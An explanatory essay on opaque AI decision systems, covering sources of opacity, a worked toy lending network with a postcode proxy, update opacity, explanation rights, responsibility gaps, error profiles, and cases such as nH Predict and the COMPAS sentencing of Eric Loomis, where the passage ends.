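# The black-box problem in autonomous decision-making and the harms of opaque agents

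## What makes a decision system a black box

A system is a black box when people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Many systems that help make decisions about people now fit that description. Legge (2026), in an explainer for the Stanford Graduate School of Business, gives as examples AI models that review loan applications, assign hospital beds and screen job candidates. Other systems, called agents, choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. When an agent's workings are obscure, people may learn of a mistake only from its effects.

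Harvard Design Magazine traces the term "black box" to the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command in the Second World War, where it referred to primitive computers that guided night raids. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), then applied it to any system whose users control it by input and output and cannot reach its inner workings. Ross Ashby's textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) includes "Black Box theory", which deals with systems only partly open to direct observation. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (Longo and Kudina, 2026) notes that the computer scientist John McCarthy was already calling opacity the "disease" of AI systems in 1974. Eurozine recounts a 1987 conversation in *Der Spiegel* whose moderator, Michael Haller, remarked that complex operations were often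 impenetrable even to their programmers.

The law professor Frank Pasquale made the phrase "black box" popular with *The Black Box Society*, his 2015 book on secret algorithms in search, finance and credit. Rubel points out in a review of the book that Pasquale uses the phrase to mean both the data recorder in an aeroplane and a system whose workings are mysterious. Pasquale uses both senses because the firms he describes record people closely, while those people cannot see what the firms do with the record. The pairing is odd, though, because airlines install flight recorders so that investigators can find out what went wrong.

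### Three sources of opacity

Opacity is the property of being a black box to a given person, who may be a user, someone affected by the decision, an auditor or the developer. Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the machine "thinks"* identifies three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, as when a lender withholds its scoring formula. This is opacity by secrecy, and disclosure through a court order or a leak would end it. The second is lack of technical skill, as when the lender publishes its code and a hired expert could read it but the applicant cannot. The third is the scale and form of the learned model, which match human reasoning so poorly that even an expert with full access cannot understand it. This is structural opacity, and most of the difficulty with black boxes depends on how much of it they have.

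In *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser observes that Burrell's paper never defines opacity. He reads her category of scale and form as a variant of an idea from Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science who wrote about computer simulations. Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know, at that time, every element of the process that matters for knowledge of it. He called it essentially opaque if the person's own nature makes such knowledge impossible.

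The word "every" makes this a strict standard. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) applied the idea to large language models (systems that learn from text to produce text). A reader asked whether it also covered refrigerators, bicycles and X-ray machines, none of which the reader understood. Schliesser answered that it depends on the circumstances, because opacity is relative to whoever bears responsibility. Another reader proposed a more usable test, which is whether the relevant experts can reconstruct why something failed. A refrigerator is fairly transparent by that test, even if its owner doesn't understand it.

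Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, calls Humphreys's account too narrow. He agrees that simulations contain too many computations to follow, but thinks an adequate definition has to cover more than that. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, reads both Burrell and Humphreys as tracing opacity to limits in the person. He argues that some opacity in machine learning has a different origin and would remain even if those limits were removed.

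Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle, and hold that virtually every system trained on large datasets has both. Their claim about opacity in practice is hard to dispute, and they add that developers may retrain a system within weeks, before anyone has finished reviewing the old version. Their case for opacity in principle is weaker. It rests partly on mathematics that nobody has worked out yet but somebody still may, and partly on programs that rewrite themselves while running, which an ordinary trained network does not do. It also rests on layers whose meaning people cannot identify.

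### A network small enough to read

A neural network is a series of simple arithmetic operations. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the sum on. In many designs, the unit first replaces any negative sum with zero. To set the weights during training, a program compares the network's outputs with the right answers for many examples, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats.

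Take an invented lender whose network has three inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1: income, a number that stands for the applicant's postcode, and years at the current address. It has two units and a final score:

- h1 = max(0, 2 × income − postcode)
- h2 = max(0, postcode + years − 0.5)
- score = h1 + 0.5 × h2, and the lender approves at 0.5 or more.

An applicant has income 0.4, postcode 0.9 and years 0.2. For h1, the sum is 0.8 − 0.9, which is negative, so h1 is 0. For h2, the sum is 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6. The score is 0 + 0.3 = 0.3, and the lender refuses. The table shows the same calculation for three other people.

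| Income | Postcode | Years | h1 | h2 | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | refused |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | approved |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | refused |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | approved |

The first two applicants differ only in where they live. Anyone can work out the reason by hand, because h1 subtracts postcode before income has any effect. Someone with 0.2 years at an address in district 0.9 needs an income of 0.55 to get the loan, while the same person in district 0.1 needs 0.30. That gap is an embedded value, a judgement about what matters that is built into the system's target, data, training or threshold. Postcode is a proxy here, a measurable quantity used in place of the one of interest, which is presumably whether the applicant will repay. In the last row, a person with no income gets the loan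 because of a long stay in district 0.9. The lender surely never intended this, and a reviewer would catch it in minutes.

This two-unit network can be understood by reading its weights because its inputs have names and each unit's function can be described in a sentence. Each unit is either at zero or above it, so there are at most four combinations to check, and within each one the score is a weighted sum. With 300 units and as many inputs, there can be up to 2^300 combinations, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. Large networks have billions of weights. Reading one billion of them at one a second would take about 32 years and leave the reader with only a list of numbers. In a language model, the inputs are fragments of words, the intermediate quantities have no names, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated patterns. Researchers call such units polysemantic, and one proposed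 explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) borrows terms for two kinds of opacity. Inference opacity is experts' inability to explain, by inspecting a model, why it gives a particular output for a particular input. He attributes this to models having more parameters than human short-term memory can hold. Training opacity is the inability to explain how the data produced the model's weights. Even the order of the training examples can substantially change the final model.

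Longo and Kudina go further and describe opacity as necessary for what such systems achieve, because a network finds patterns people can't by relating more variables at once than human intuition can handle. That is partly an empirical question, and the answer depends on whether simpler models do the same jobs as well.

### Where values get in

The postcode weight is only one way for a judgement to enter. The same lender makes or inherits others at five points:

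- The choice of target. The lender may train the network to predict full repayment within a year, or profit per customer, or whether the customer will ever miss a payment. A borrower who pays late and runs up fees is a failure on one of these targets and a success on another.
- The labels, meaning the answers in the training examples. If they record what past loan officers decided, the network learns to imitate the officers, prejudices included. If they record repayment, they exist only for people who got a loan, and the network learns nothing directly about those whom the officers turned away.
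- The cost of each kind of error. Training shrinks a total, and somebody decides how much a missed default adds to it compared with a wrongful refusal. Counting them equally is also a decision.
- What training generalises to. Suppose that in the lender's records low income and district 0.9 always occur together. A network that relies on income and one that relies on postcode then fit the records equally well, and come apart only when a well-paid applicant from district 0.9 turns up.
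- The threshold. Suppose the score is a reliable probability of repayment p, a default costs the lender 4 and a good customer turned away costs it 1. Approval pays when p × 1 ≥ (1 − p) × 4, so the threshold is 0.8. Add 3 for the harm to a person wrongly refused, and it falls to 0.5.

People choose the target, the labels, the error costs and the threshold, and these choices usually leave traces in code, contracts or minutes. They are opaque mostly because they are kept secret, so disclosure can reveal them. The model's reliance on postcode over income, however, came from generalisation. Nobody at the lender chose it, and no document records it. It exists only in the weights, where structural opacity hides it. Testing can reveal it, but only if somebody thinks to try a well-paid applicant from district 0.9.

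Longo and Kudina would object to this search for values inside the machine. They call it a category mistake to treat technical disclosure as if it delivered political meaning. They argue that the public may not understand published code, and that people can learn to judge and contest a system without seeing inside it, as drivers have done in working out how to game Uber's surge pricing. Longo and Kudina are right that disclosure may not produce understanding, and the lender's choice of target is a fact about the lender. But the minus sign in front of postcode is inside the network. A driver who has learned to exploit a pricing rule still cannot tell whether it treats her district worse than the next one unless someone collects figures from both.

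### When the system acts

In the loan example, a loan officer could overrule the score. Wood and Rebera use a security example to show how autonomy can remove this check. An opaque recognition system flags an unarmed man as a threat. If the system only advises, a guard checks the video, sees no weapon, and takes no action. If the same system is part of a weapon that selects and engages targets, possibly beyond radio range, there may be nobody who can stop the mistake once it has begun. Opacity also makes the mistake harder to prevent, because commanders who do not know which scenes cause the system to make errors cannot write rules to keep it away from them.

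Giving a person a stop button is of limited help. Wood and Rebera note that supervisors may be too slow (no human can intervene in high-frequency trading), may be unable to follow every step, and may trust the machine too readily. They propose training people of sound judgement who know enough about a system to decide when to use it. That is reasonable advice for deployment, but it helps much less once the system is running where people can't intervene.

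An agent's errors also add up over many steps. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, it completes a 100-step task without an error about 37% of the time. This estimate is rough, and an agent may notice and correct some of its errors. A misplaced value, unlike a random error, biases step after step in the same direction, and each result becomes the starting point for the next action.

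Schliesser compares investigating a language model's failure with investigating a plane crash. Crash investigators recover the flight recorder and lay out the wreckage in a hangar to work back to the cause. He argues that with a language model, investigators can establish that its output contributed to a disaster, but they cannot be wholly confident which instructions or internal states produced that output. He knows of no equivalent of the flight recorder for these models and wonders whether one is possible at reasonable cost. Keeping a log of an agent's actions is easy enough, but the log leaves out why the agent took them.

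A model may also change while it is in use. Developers update models when conditions no longer match the training data, for example because a hospital has replaced its records software or a wealthier population has moved into the district. An update can create what Hatherley calls update opacity, where experts cannot say, on inspection, why the current version gives y for an input x when the previous version gave z. In his example, a doctor enters a patient's details and gets one diagnosis. After an update, she enters the same details for a second patient who is alike in every relevant respect and gets a different diagnosis. The newer diagnosis is not necessarily better. The same conflict can arise between two hospitals that update their copies of the model separately.

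In the lender's network, such a change is easy to trace. Raising only the weight on h2, from 0.5 to 0.9, increases the first applicant's score from 0.3 to 0.54 and turns a refusal into an approval. Retraining a large network, by contrast, can change all of its weights at once.

By the time a model is updated, its users have learned when to trust it. Hatherley cites work by Bansal and colleagues (2019) in which updates disrupted that knowledge, and the joint performance of people and model fell sharply, recovering only as people relearned. The same work defines a compatibility score as the fraction of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. Suppose the old model is right on 90 cases in 100, and the new one is right on 84 of those 90 and on 9 of the other 10. Accuracy rises to 93%, but compatibility is 84/90, or about 0.93, and the new model is wrong on six cases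 where users had good reason to trust the old one. Developers can train for higher compatibility, but requiring a perfect score would rule out any improvement that gets even one previously correct case wrong.

Hatherley argues that this worry is not a double standard, even though human experts change their minds too, because a colleague can answer questions about the change and one model may affect millions of decisions at once. The point about scale seems stronger, since people's accounts of their own reasons are not always reliable.

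Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue in *Update Opacity* that telling users about every update would overwhelm them with trivial details, while telling them nothing would leave them relying on an outdated understanding of the system. They also note that the EU's AI Act requires a fresh assessment of a high-risk system only after a "substantial modification", although many smaller changes also affect how people should interpret the outputs. They propose disclosure thresholds so that each group of users hears about the changes that matter to its work. A doctor would then learn that the model had changed and roughly where, but not why her patient's diagnosis had changed.

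### Readable models and explanations after the fact

There are two broad ways to respond to a black box. One is to use a readable model instead, simple enough for a person to follow from input to decision, such as a short list of rules or the lender's two-unit network. The other is to keep the black box and add a post hoc explanation, which a separate method or the model itself produces after the decision. The explanation needs to be faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the decision. An explanation can be plausible, and even contain only true statements, without being faithful.

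A common post hoc technique is to change the inputs slightly and see how the output changes. Raising the first applicant's income from 0.4 to 0.44 leaves her score at 0.3, because h1 is still zero, while raising her postcode from 0.9 to 1.0 lifts the score to 0.35. Someone explaining the decision from these results would say that income made no difference and that her postcode counted in her favour. Both statements are correct for small changes, but they are badly misleading as an account of the refusal, since she would have got the loan with a postcode of 0.3 or below. The error is easy to see in this example because we can check the explanation against the formulas, but a real black box has no such simple formulas to check against.

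Hatherley argues that post hoc methods can only approximate a model's reasoning and may therefore produce rationalisations. He cites a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues in which such methods gave intuitively reassuring explanations even for untrained models. Post hoc methods also describe only one version of a model at a time, so they cannot explain a change between versions.

The claim to test is that the black-box problem is recalcitrant, meaning that it persists despite disclosure, skill and ordinary effort. Each of these addresses one of Burrell's sources of opacity. Disclosure ends secrecy, skill ends technical illiteracy, and effort is the remaining remedy to try against scale and form. Whether opacity wrongs the people it affects is a separate, moral question, and whether some remedies are impossible is a question for mathematical proof. The claim would fail if readable models performed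 the same tasks as well as black boxes, if someone could show that explanations of large models were faithful, or if someone could read a large network well enough to find a postcode weight that nobody knew to look for. Cases where experts have the code, the weights and the time, but still cannot say why the system did what it did, support the claim.

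## Philosophical arguments about decisions nobody can explain

Suppose the lender's network had 300 units instead of two, and nobody, including the people who trained it, could tell the applicant from district 0.9 why it turned her down. Philosophers disagree about whether the lender, besides denying her a loan, has wronged her by deciding this way, and those who think so disagree about what the wrong is. The remedy depends on the answer. If she needs a fact she can act on, the lender may be able to supply it without interpreting the network, but if the lender owed her a proper weighing of her case, nothing it tells her afterwards will make up for not having done so.

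### What the applicant needs to know

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, builds her case on an interest-based account of rights. On this account, people have a right when they share a weighty interest, something regularly threatens it, and protecting it does not cost too much. Her argument has five steps:

1. People have an interest in informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to put their interests and values to decision-makers and to fit their conduct to the rules.
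2. This interest matters most in institutions that are hierarchical and non-voluntary, where other people hold power and leaving is not a real option.
3. Opacity seriously threatens the interest.
4. People need explanations of the rules, both causal and normative, to protect it.
5. The cost of providing those explanations is tolerable.

A causal explanation would show the applicant how the lender's rules led to the refusal. She would learn from it that an income of 0.55 would get her the loan, and could plan for that. A normative explanation would give the lender's reasons for having those rules. She could then dispute those reasons, for example by replying that her district is no evidence of whether she pays her debts.

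Vredenburgh asks for the rules and not for every step of the computation, which makes the demand look modest. For the two-unit network, the rule fits on a line. For a network of 300 units, there may be no accurate statement of the rule much shorter than the network itself, and the lender could then respect the right only by not using that network for loans. The fifth step now has to bear most of the weight, because the price of an explanation has become whatever accuracy the lender gives up by switching to a readable model. (Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that for many such decisions it gives up very little.)

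*No right to an explanation* disputes this conclusion, arguing that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, nobody has such a right. The paper distinguishes several things people might mean by the right, including a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision and a right based on public reason, the idea that those in power must justify its use in terms all reasonable citizens could accept. The fourth step of Vredenburgh's argument seems the most open to doubt, because a fresh human review or a chance to correct the data would protect some of the same interest without an explanation. But an applicant who does not know that her postcode counted against her has little idea what to ask the reviewer to check.

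The philosopher Seth Lazar makes a related argument about the public as a whole. He holds that governing power must be open to being widely known and challenged, and that opaque computational systems may make this impossible, according to *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, MINT Lab's notice of his paper. His argument does not depend on any one applicant wanting an explanation, and it applies more naturally to a visa office or a large social media platform than to a small lender.

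In his 2022 paper *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Bram Vaassen argues that people lose some of their autonomy when opaque systems make life-changing decisions about them. People who know what causes an outcome can see what to change to get a different one. Without that knowledge, they cannot effectively shape their lives around their own goals. This can happen even if the system is unbiased and makes no mistakes. For example, if a perfectly accurate lending system rejects an applicant without explaining what would change its decision, the applicant still doesn't know how to get the loan.

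Vaassen's complaint is in one way easier to address than Vredenburgh's. Anyone who can run the network can raise the income entry until the decision changes and report that 0.55 would have been enough, without examining the network's internal workings. But that advice may not stay true. Suppose the applicant raises her income to 0.55, but in the meantime the lender retrains the network and the weight on h2 falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If nothing else has changed, her score is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.44, and the lender refuses her again. This is a practical harm of what Hatherley calls update opacity.

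A sceptic can reply that people have always planned around decisions they could not inspect. Job applicants rarely learn why the employer chose someone else, and few would say they had lost their autonomy. This reply works for isolated decisions, since one inscrutable lender among twenty is only a nuisance. But if all twenty license the same model, a rejected applicant has nowhere else to go and no way of finding out what she is doing wrong.

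### What the lender owes her

In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* (2023), David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue that people who make decisions about others owe them duties of consideration. These duties are partly epistemic, concerning how decision-makers form beliefs about a person, and partly practical, concerning the reasons they act on. Applied to the lender, the argument is roughly that it considers an applicant properly only if it bases its decision on relevant facts about her. If it relies on a network it cannot interpret, it does not know which facts produced the decision, so it cannot be confident that it has considered her properly, and sometimes it will not have done so.

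On this account, a decision can breach the duty even if it is correct or welcome. The applicant with no income got a loan because of her long stay in district 0.9. She was presumably pleased, but nobody had considered whether she could pay it back.

The best-known objection is that humans do no better. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (John Zerilli and three co-authors, 2019) reviews evidence that human decisions also have serious transparency problems. They worry that regulators will hold machines to a standard that no loan officer could meet. An officer asked to justify a refusal cannot report what her neurons did. She cites beliefs and aims: the applicant's income looked too low, and the bank wants its money back. Zerilli and his co-authors think justifications of algorithmic decisions should take the same form, and that demanding that a system's architecture be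 exposed is excessive. According to *AI and the expert* (Ross, 2022), Günther and Kasirzadeh disagree. They accept that there may be a double standard but think the higher standard for AI is appropriate.

The objection shows that opacity cannot be the whole complaint, since nobody proposes to abolish loan officers. It is less convincing about what counts as a good enough explanation. "Your income was too low" is a fair reason to give the first applicant, who would have got the loan if she had earned more, but it leaves out the amount subtracted for her postcode. A loan officer might hide the same thing, even from herself, but her manager can question her and hold her to the reason she gave when the next applicant comes in. And if human decisions are as opaque as Zerilli and his co-authors say, that could equally be a reason to demand more of people.

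### Who answers for the mistake

In his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias starts from the traditional view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it will behave and have enough control over it. He argues that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict, even in principle, what a machine that learns as it operates will do, so blaming either of them would be unjust. Unless the machine itself can bear the blame, nobody will be responsible for some harms. Matthias thought society had to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face this gap in responsibility.

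His argument depends on unpredictability, which is not the same as opacity. A network of 300 units with fixed weights is opaque, but it can give the same output for the same input, and its owner can measure how often it is wrong. A two-unit network that retrains itself every night is simple enough to read each morning, but nobody can predict in January how it will treat applicants in June. A large agent that keeps learning while it works is both opaque and unpredictable.

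Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, rejects the claim that such harms are unforeseeable. Doctors cannot foresee how every patient will respond to treatment, yet they are held responsible for falling below a standard of care. Environmental law can require a factory to control its harmful effects with the best available technology. Kroll argues that calling a system's effects unforeseeable excuses its failures in advance. The lender seems negligent even if it did not foresee that a person with no income would get a loan, because it could have foreseen that a network trained on patchy records would make some mistakes, and it could have looked for them.

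This reply narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because some harm will still happen after a developer has done all the testing anyone could reasonably ask for. Doctors and regulators can treat such harm from a drug as misfortune because they broadly agree on how to test drugs. No comparable agreement exists yet for autonomous agents.

The lawyer Yavar Bathaee finds a similar gap in American law. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, sorts legal tests of intent into three groups and argues that a black box can rarely satisfy any of them:

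- Effect intent asks whether someone meant to bring about a prohibited result, such as a manipulated market price. If a trading system finds a profitable strategy that happens to move prices, its operator may not have known in advance what it would do.
- Basis intent looks at a person's reasons for acting, as parts of constitutional, securities and antitrust law do. Nobody can examine the reasons if the system that produced the decision is opaque.
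- Gatekeeping intent is something a claimant must prove before a body of law will help at all. The main example is discriminatory intent under the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution.

Tests of causation are similarly hard to apply. Many depend on what a person could have foreseen, and to sue in a federal court, a claimant must show an injury fairly traceable to the conduct she complains of. Courts usually settle such questions with evidence about people, such as their emails, memos and answers under cross-examination. Bathaee wrote before language models could produce pages of text about their own reasoning. Such text resembles a memo, but it helps a court only if it faithfully describes how the model reached its decision.

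Bathaee also rejects two obvious remedies. Requiring a certain degree of transparency would effectively ban any kind of AI that cannot meet it, and the cost of compliance would keep new firms out. He thinks strict liability, which makes a firm pay for harm whether or not it was at fault, would fail too, because a firm that cannot foresee what its system will do cannot take the precautions that strict liability should encourage. He proposes a sliding scale instead. Where AI only contributes to a human decision, the existing tests still work to some extent. Where it acts autonomously, liability should depend on how transparent it is, what limits its makers or users placed on it, and how vigilantly they watched it.

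The case against strict liability is the weakest part of this argument. A lender that cannot predict which applicants its network will misclassify can still measure how many it misclassifies, buy insurance on that basis, and stop using the network if the premium is too high. Strict liability gives the lender a reason to do all three. But it does not help with tests such as discriminatory intent, which require the claimant to show what somebody meant.

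### Trust without understanding

Someone who has suffered no harm may still wonder whether to rely on an opaque system. In *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, von Eschenbach (2021) argues that people who do not understand how a system reaches its conclusions cannot tell how far to trust it, and that an analysis of trust shows it requires transparency. He considers techniques for opening the black box promising, but thinks they have so far done little to make it less opaque to most observers. He therefore recommends making the surrounding system of people and institutions more trustworthy, and letting trust in the AI follow from that. For example, a lender that uses an opaque network would have to open its auditors and complaints office to inspection.

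Medicine offers a strong counterexample to the claim that trust requires understanding. In his 2019 paper *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Patients had good reason to take both drugs because the drugs demonstrably helped. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, verifying that a method is accurate can matter more than explaining how it works.

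London's argument is convincing for a system that reads scans, because a later biopsy can show whether the system was right. It transfers less well to the lender, because nobody finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Developers also retrain models, whereas an aspirin tablet stays the same from year to year. And a trial shows whether a treatment works on average, which may be all a patient wants to know, but good average accuracy doesn't answer the applicant's complaint that the lender marked her down for living in district 0.9.

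Ross compares trusting an opaque system to trusting a human expert. People evacuate before a hurricane because of forecasts they could not check, and she thinks they act responsibly. A patient would need something like medical training to follow her doctor's reasoning fully. On this view, people call for transparency mainly to establish that a system is trustworthy, and an opaque system may be acceptable if they can establish that by other means. Ross also considers what would be lost without such systems, since the speed and capacity that make them opaque also make them useful in health, agriculture and climate. The philosopher Scott Robbins would keep opaque systems out of what he calls morally sensitive contexts, such as sentencing and lending, because the decision-maker there must make sure that inappropriate considerations play no part. Ross would extend the same caution to any decision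 that can substantially affect people's welfare, including decisions about global food production, but she thinks an opaque system will sometimes be the better choice even there.

The comparison with experts only partly holds. A cardiologist's reasoning is opaque to her patient, but another cardiologist can follow it and object. The patient's difficulty is Burrell's second source of opacity, lack of skill. Ross herself says that for very complex models there may be nobody who understands how much each piece of data mattered. People can still judge a model by its track record, which is one way laypeople judge experts whose arguments they cannot assess. A track record is a good basis for trust as long as new cases resemble past ones.

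### Whether opacity is a choice

Kroll thinks all these arguments make a category error by treating opacity as a property of certain machines, when it belongs to the people who chose to use them. Whoever deploys a system has decided that it is fit for some purpose and must have had reasons, which outsiders can ask for. He describes two ways to understand a system without tracing its computations. Intensional understanding comes from its design: what its makers wanted it to do, which alternatives they considered, and why they rejected them. Extensional understanding comes from measuring its inputs, outputs and effects on people.

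One of Kroll's examples is a credit model that learns to use the quality of borrowers' clothing. Good clothes may well correlate with income, but they do not make anyone creditworthy, and anyone who reviewed the model properly would reject it without studying its parameters. Kroll calls it malpractice for developers to apply a learning method to data without asking what the result should capture. He does not accept complexity as an excuse either, since aircraft are complex and their makers still give robust guarantees of safety.

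In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) explain why people might choose opacity. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party acts on behalf of another who cannot fully observe what it does. Here the principal is the public, and the agent is the lender, employer or government office that runs the system, not the software itself. Even private firms have some duties to the public under anti-discrimination and consumer laws. But the firm pays to improve its system, while much of the harm from its errors falls on other people. It may therefore put too little effort into quality, or fix only the errors that its critics will notice, and secrecy keeps the public from finding out.

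Automation keeps this problem but moves the discretion to an earlier point, when somebody designs or buys the system. Amazon developed a CV-screening tool that was meant to make hiring more neutral, but it put women at a disadvantage. Cofone and Strandburg trace this to training the tool on the company's male-dominated hiring history, so that one biased design decision replaced many biased hiring decisions.

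Firms usually defend secrecy by warning that people would game the system. Cofone and Strandburg reply that disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only when four conditions hold: the system relies on a proxy loose enough to exploit, the disclosure concerns something people can change, the change is worth the money and effort, and it doesn't make them genuinely more eligible. Raising one's income to get a loan doesn't meet the last condition, because it makes the applicant a better risk. Moving house to get a better postcode score would count as gaming, but the expense makes it less likely to be worthwhile. Firms also appeal to trade secrets, which Cofone and Strandburg argue makes little sense when the public has already paid for a system through a government contract.

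### Error profiles

The paper's main diagnostic tool is the error profile, a breakdown of how often a system makes each kind of mistake and for whom. Cofone and Strandburg call a decision positive if it benefits the person and true if it is right from society's point of view. Refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it is therefore a false negative, and lending to someone who defaults is a false positive. The table gives invented figures for 100 applicants from each of two districts.

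| | District 0.1 | District 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (true positive) | 70 | 50 |
| Would repay, refused (false negative) | 2 | 18 |
| Would default, approved (false positive) | 18 | 2 |
| Would default, refused (true negative) | 10 | 30 |

The lender gets 20 cases in 100 wrong in both districts, so comparing accuracy would show no difference between them. But of the people who would have repaid, it refuses 2 out of 72 in district 0.1 and 18 out of 68 in district 0.9. Cofone and Strandburg call this pattern disparate asymmetry, and they find it in COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. An overall error rate can also hide a difference in accuracy between groups. In one of their examples, a system with a 10% error rate overall is 97% accurate for one group and 65% accurate for another, which is possible if the second group makes up about 22% of the people.

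A lopsided profile does not prove wrongdoing. Criminal courts should wrongly acquit more people than they wrongly convict, and a food stamp office should prefer feeding a few ineligible families to turning away eligible ones. Under the proposal, a lopsided or unequal profile would shift the burden of proof to the decision-maker, which would have to justify the pattern. If it could not, a regulator or court could order it to disclose more. Publishing the profile reveals no code and, according to the paper, raises no legitimate worry about gaming or trade secrets. Shifting the burden would also ease Bathaee's difficulty with intent, because a claimant could start from a pattern of outcomes without first proving what anyone intended.

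*The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, a June 2026 essay by Cofone, applies the idea to nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients on Medicare Advantage plans would need care after leaving hospital. The news site STAT found that managers had set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's predictions, and a US Senate investigation found that the insurer's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the tool came in. According to a lawsuit, appeals overturned about nine in ten of the denials that patients contested, but fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. Anyone with these figures could see that something was wrong without understanding the model, and the company had them for years before a court ordered it, in March 2026, to hand over internal documents.

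The case also bears on the right to explanation. Most patients who appealed won, apparently without learning how the tool worked, so contesting a decision does not always require an explanation. But very few patients appealed, which Cofone attributes to their lack of information as well as money.

### Where choice runs out

Cofone distinguishes three sources of opacity, technical complexity, a literacy gap and deliberate secrecy, which match Burrell's, and considers secrecy the most consequential. He is surely right about nH Predict and the values that people at the lender chose. His claim is harder to defend for the reliance on postcode, which nobody chose.

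The two networks described earlier fit the lender's records equally well, but network A relies on income and network B on postcode. They have the same design documents, so intensional understanding is not enough to distinguish them. They also make the same decisions on every past case, so their error profiles are identical. Cofone and Strandburg write that if two groups have the same error profile, it is reasonable to conclude that the system is unbiased. Under that test, both networks must get the same result, even though only network B penalises people for where they live.

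A well-chosen test case would distinguish the two networks, but with many inputs there are too many cases to try. Thirty yes-or-no questions already allow more than a billion combinations. Kroll says that people can always examine and explain a system's mechanisms, but he concedes that learned systems are generally hard to understand at that level and that audits can never guarantee to uncover the mechanism completely. These claims are consistent only if "always" means that a sufficiently careful designer could have built a different system.

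Building an error profile requires comparing each decision with the right answer, which the lender does not have for anyone it refused. Cofone and Strandburg suggest reviewing a sample of cases more closely or, if that is not possible, comparing approval rates across groups. An applicant also cannot learn from a profile whether she is one of the 18 people in her district whom the lender wrongly refused, so it would not satisfy Vredenburgh.

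Cofone and Strandburg say their framework covers autonomous agents if auditors find comparable measures, such as errors that consistently lean one way. But an agent's error rate can look excellent even when it makes a very harmful mistake. If an agent handles 99,999 tasks correctly and deletes a hospital's records on the next one, its error rate is 0.001%.

Defenders of the choice view can also reply that the lender did not have to use a network at all. Cofone and Strandburg argue that decision-makers control the degree of technical opacity by choosing the method, and that readable models often perform almost as well. When they do, the lender is to blame for the opacity even though it cannot now read its own network. If a readable model would perform much worse, the lender had a choice only in the sense that it could have gone without a network. Nobody has yet built a readable model that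 can write software or hold a conversation as well as a large language model. The choice view therefore handles secrecy well, but it covers structural opacity only by shifting the question to whether deploying the network was reasonable, which depends on how much worse a readable model would have performed.

Arguments of this kind can establish what the lender owes its applicants, and would hold even if it had wronged only one of them, but they cannot establish how often opaque systems do harm. With nH Predict, fewer than 200 of every 100,000 denials would have been appealed, and about nine in ten of those appeals would have succeeded. Patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so this success rate is weak evidence about the denials that were not appealed. We cannot work out how many of those were wrong from a principle about what an insurer owes its patients.

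## Court cases and public inquiries

Judges and inquiry commissioners can question an agency's staff under oath and compel it to hand over its files. Their rulings and reports are therefore the best evidence of how an opaque decision came to harm someone, but they are a poor measure of how often such harm occurs because, as with the nH Predict appeals, only contested decisions leave a record.

Five cases are unusually well documented: a sentencing score in Wisconsin, teacher ratings in Houston, fraud findings in Michigan, welfare debts in Australia and childcare benefits in the Netherlands. For each case, this section covers what made the decision, whom it harmed, what stayed hidden and why, and whether a readable system would have prevented the harm.

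### A secret score at sentencing

The company Northpointe designed the COMPAS tool (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to help prison and probation staff plan supervision and treatment. It uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to score three risks from one to ten: misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The scores are based on how people with similar histories behaved, so they describe a group rather than the individual.

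Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool, rated him high risk on all three scales. The report containing the scores carried a warning that they were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor cited them anyway, and the judge gave them as one of his reasons for ruling out probation. He imposed consecutive sentences with six years of confinement in total.

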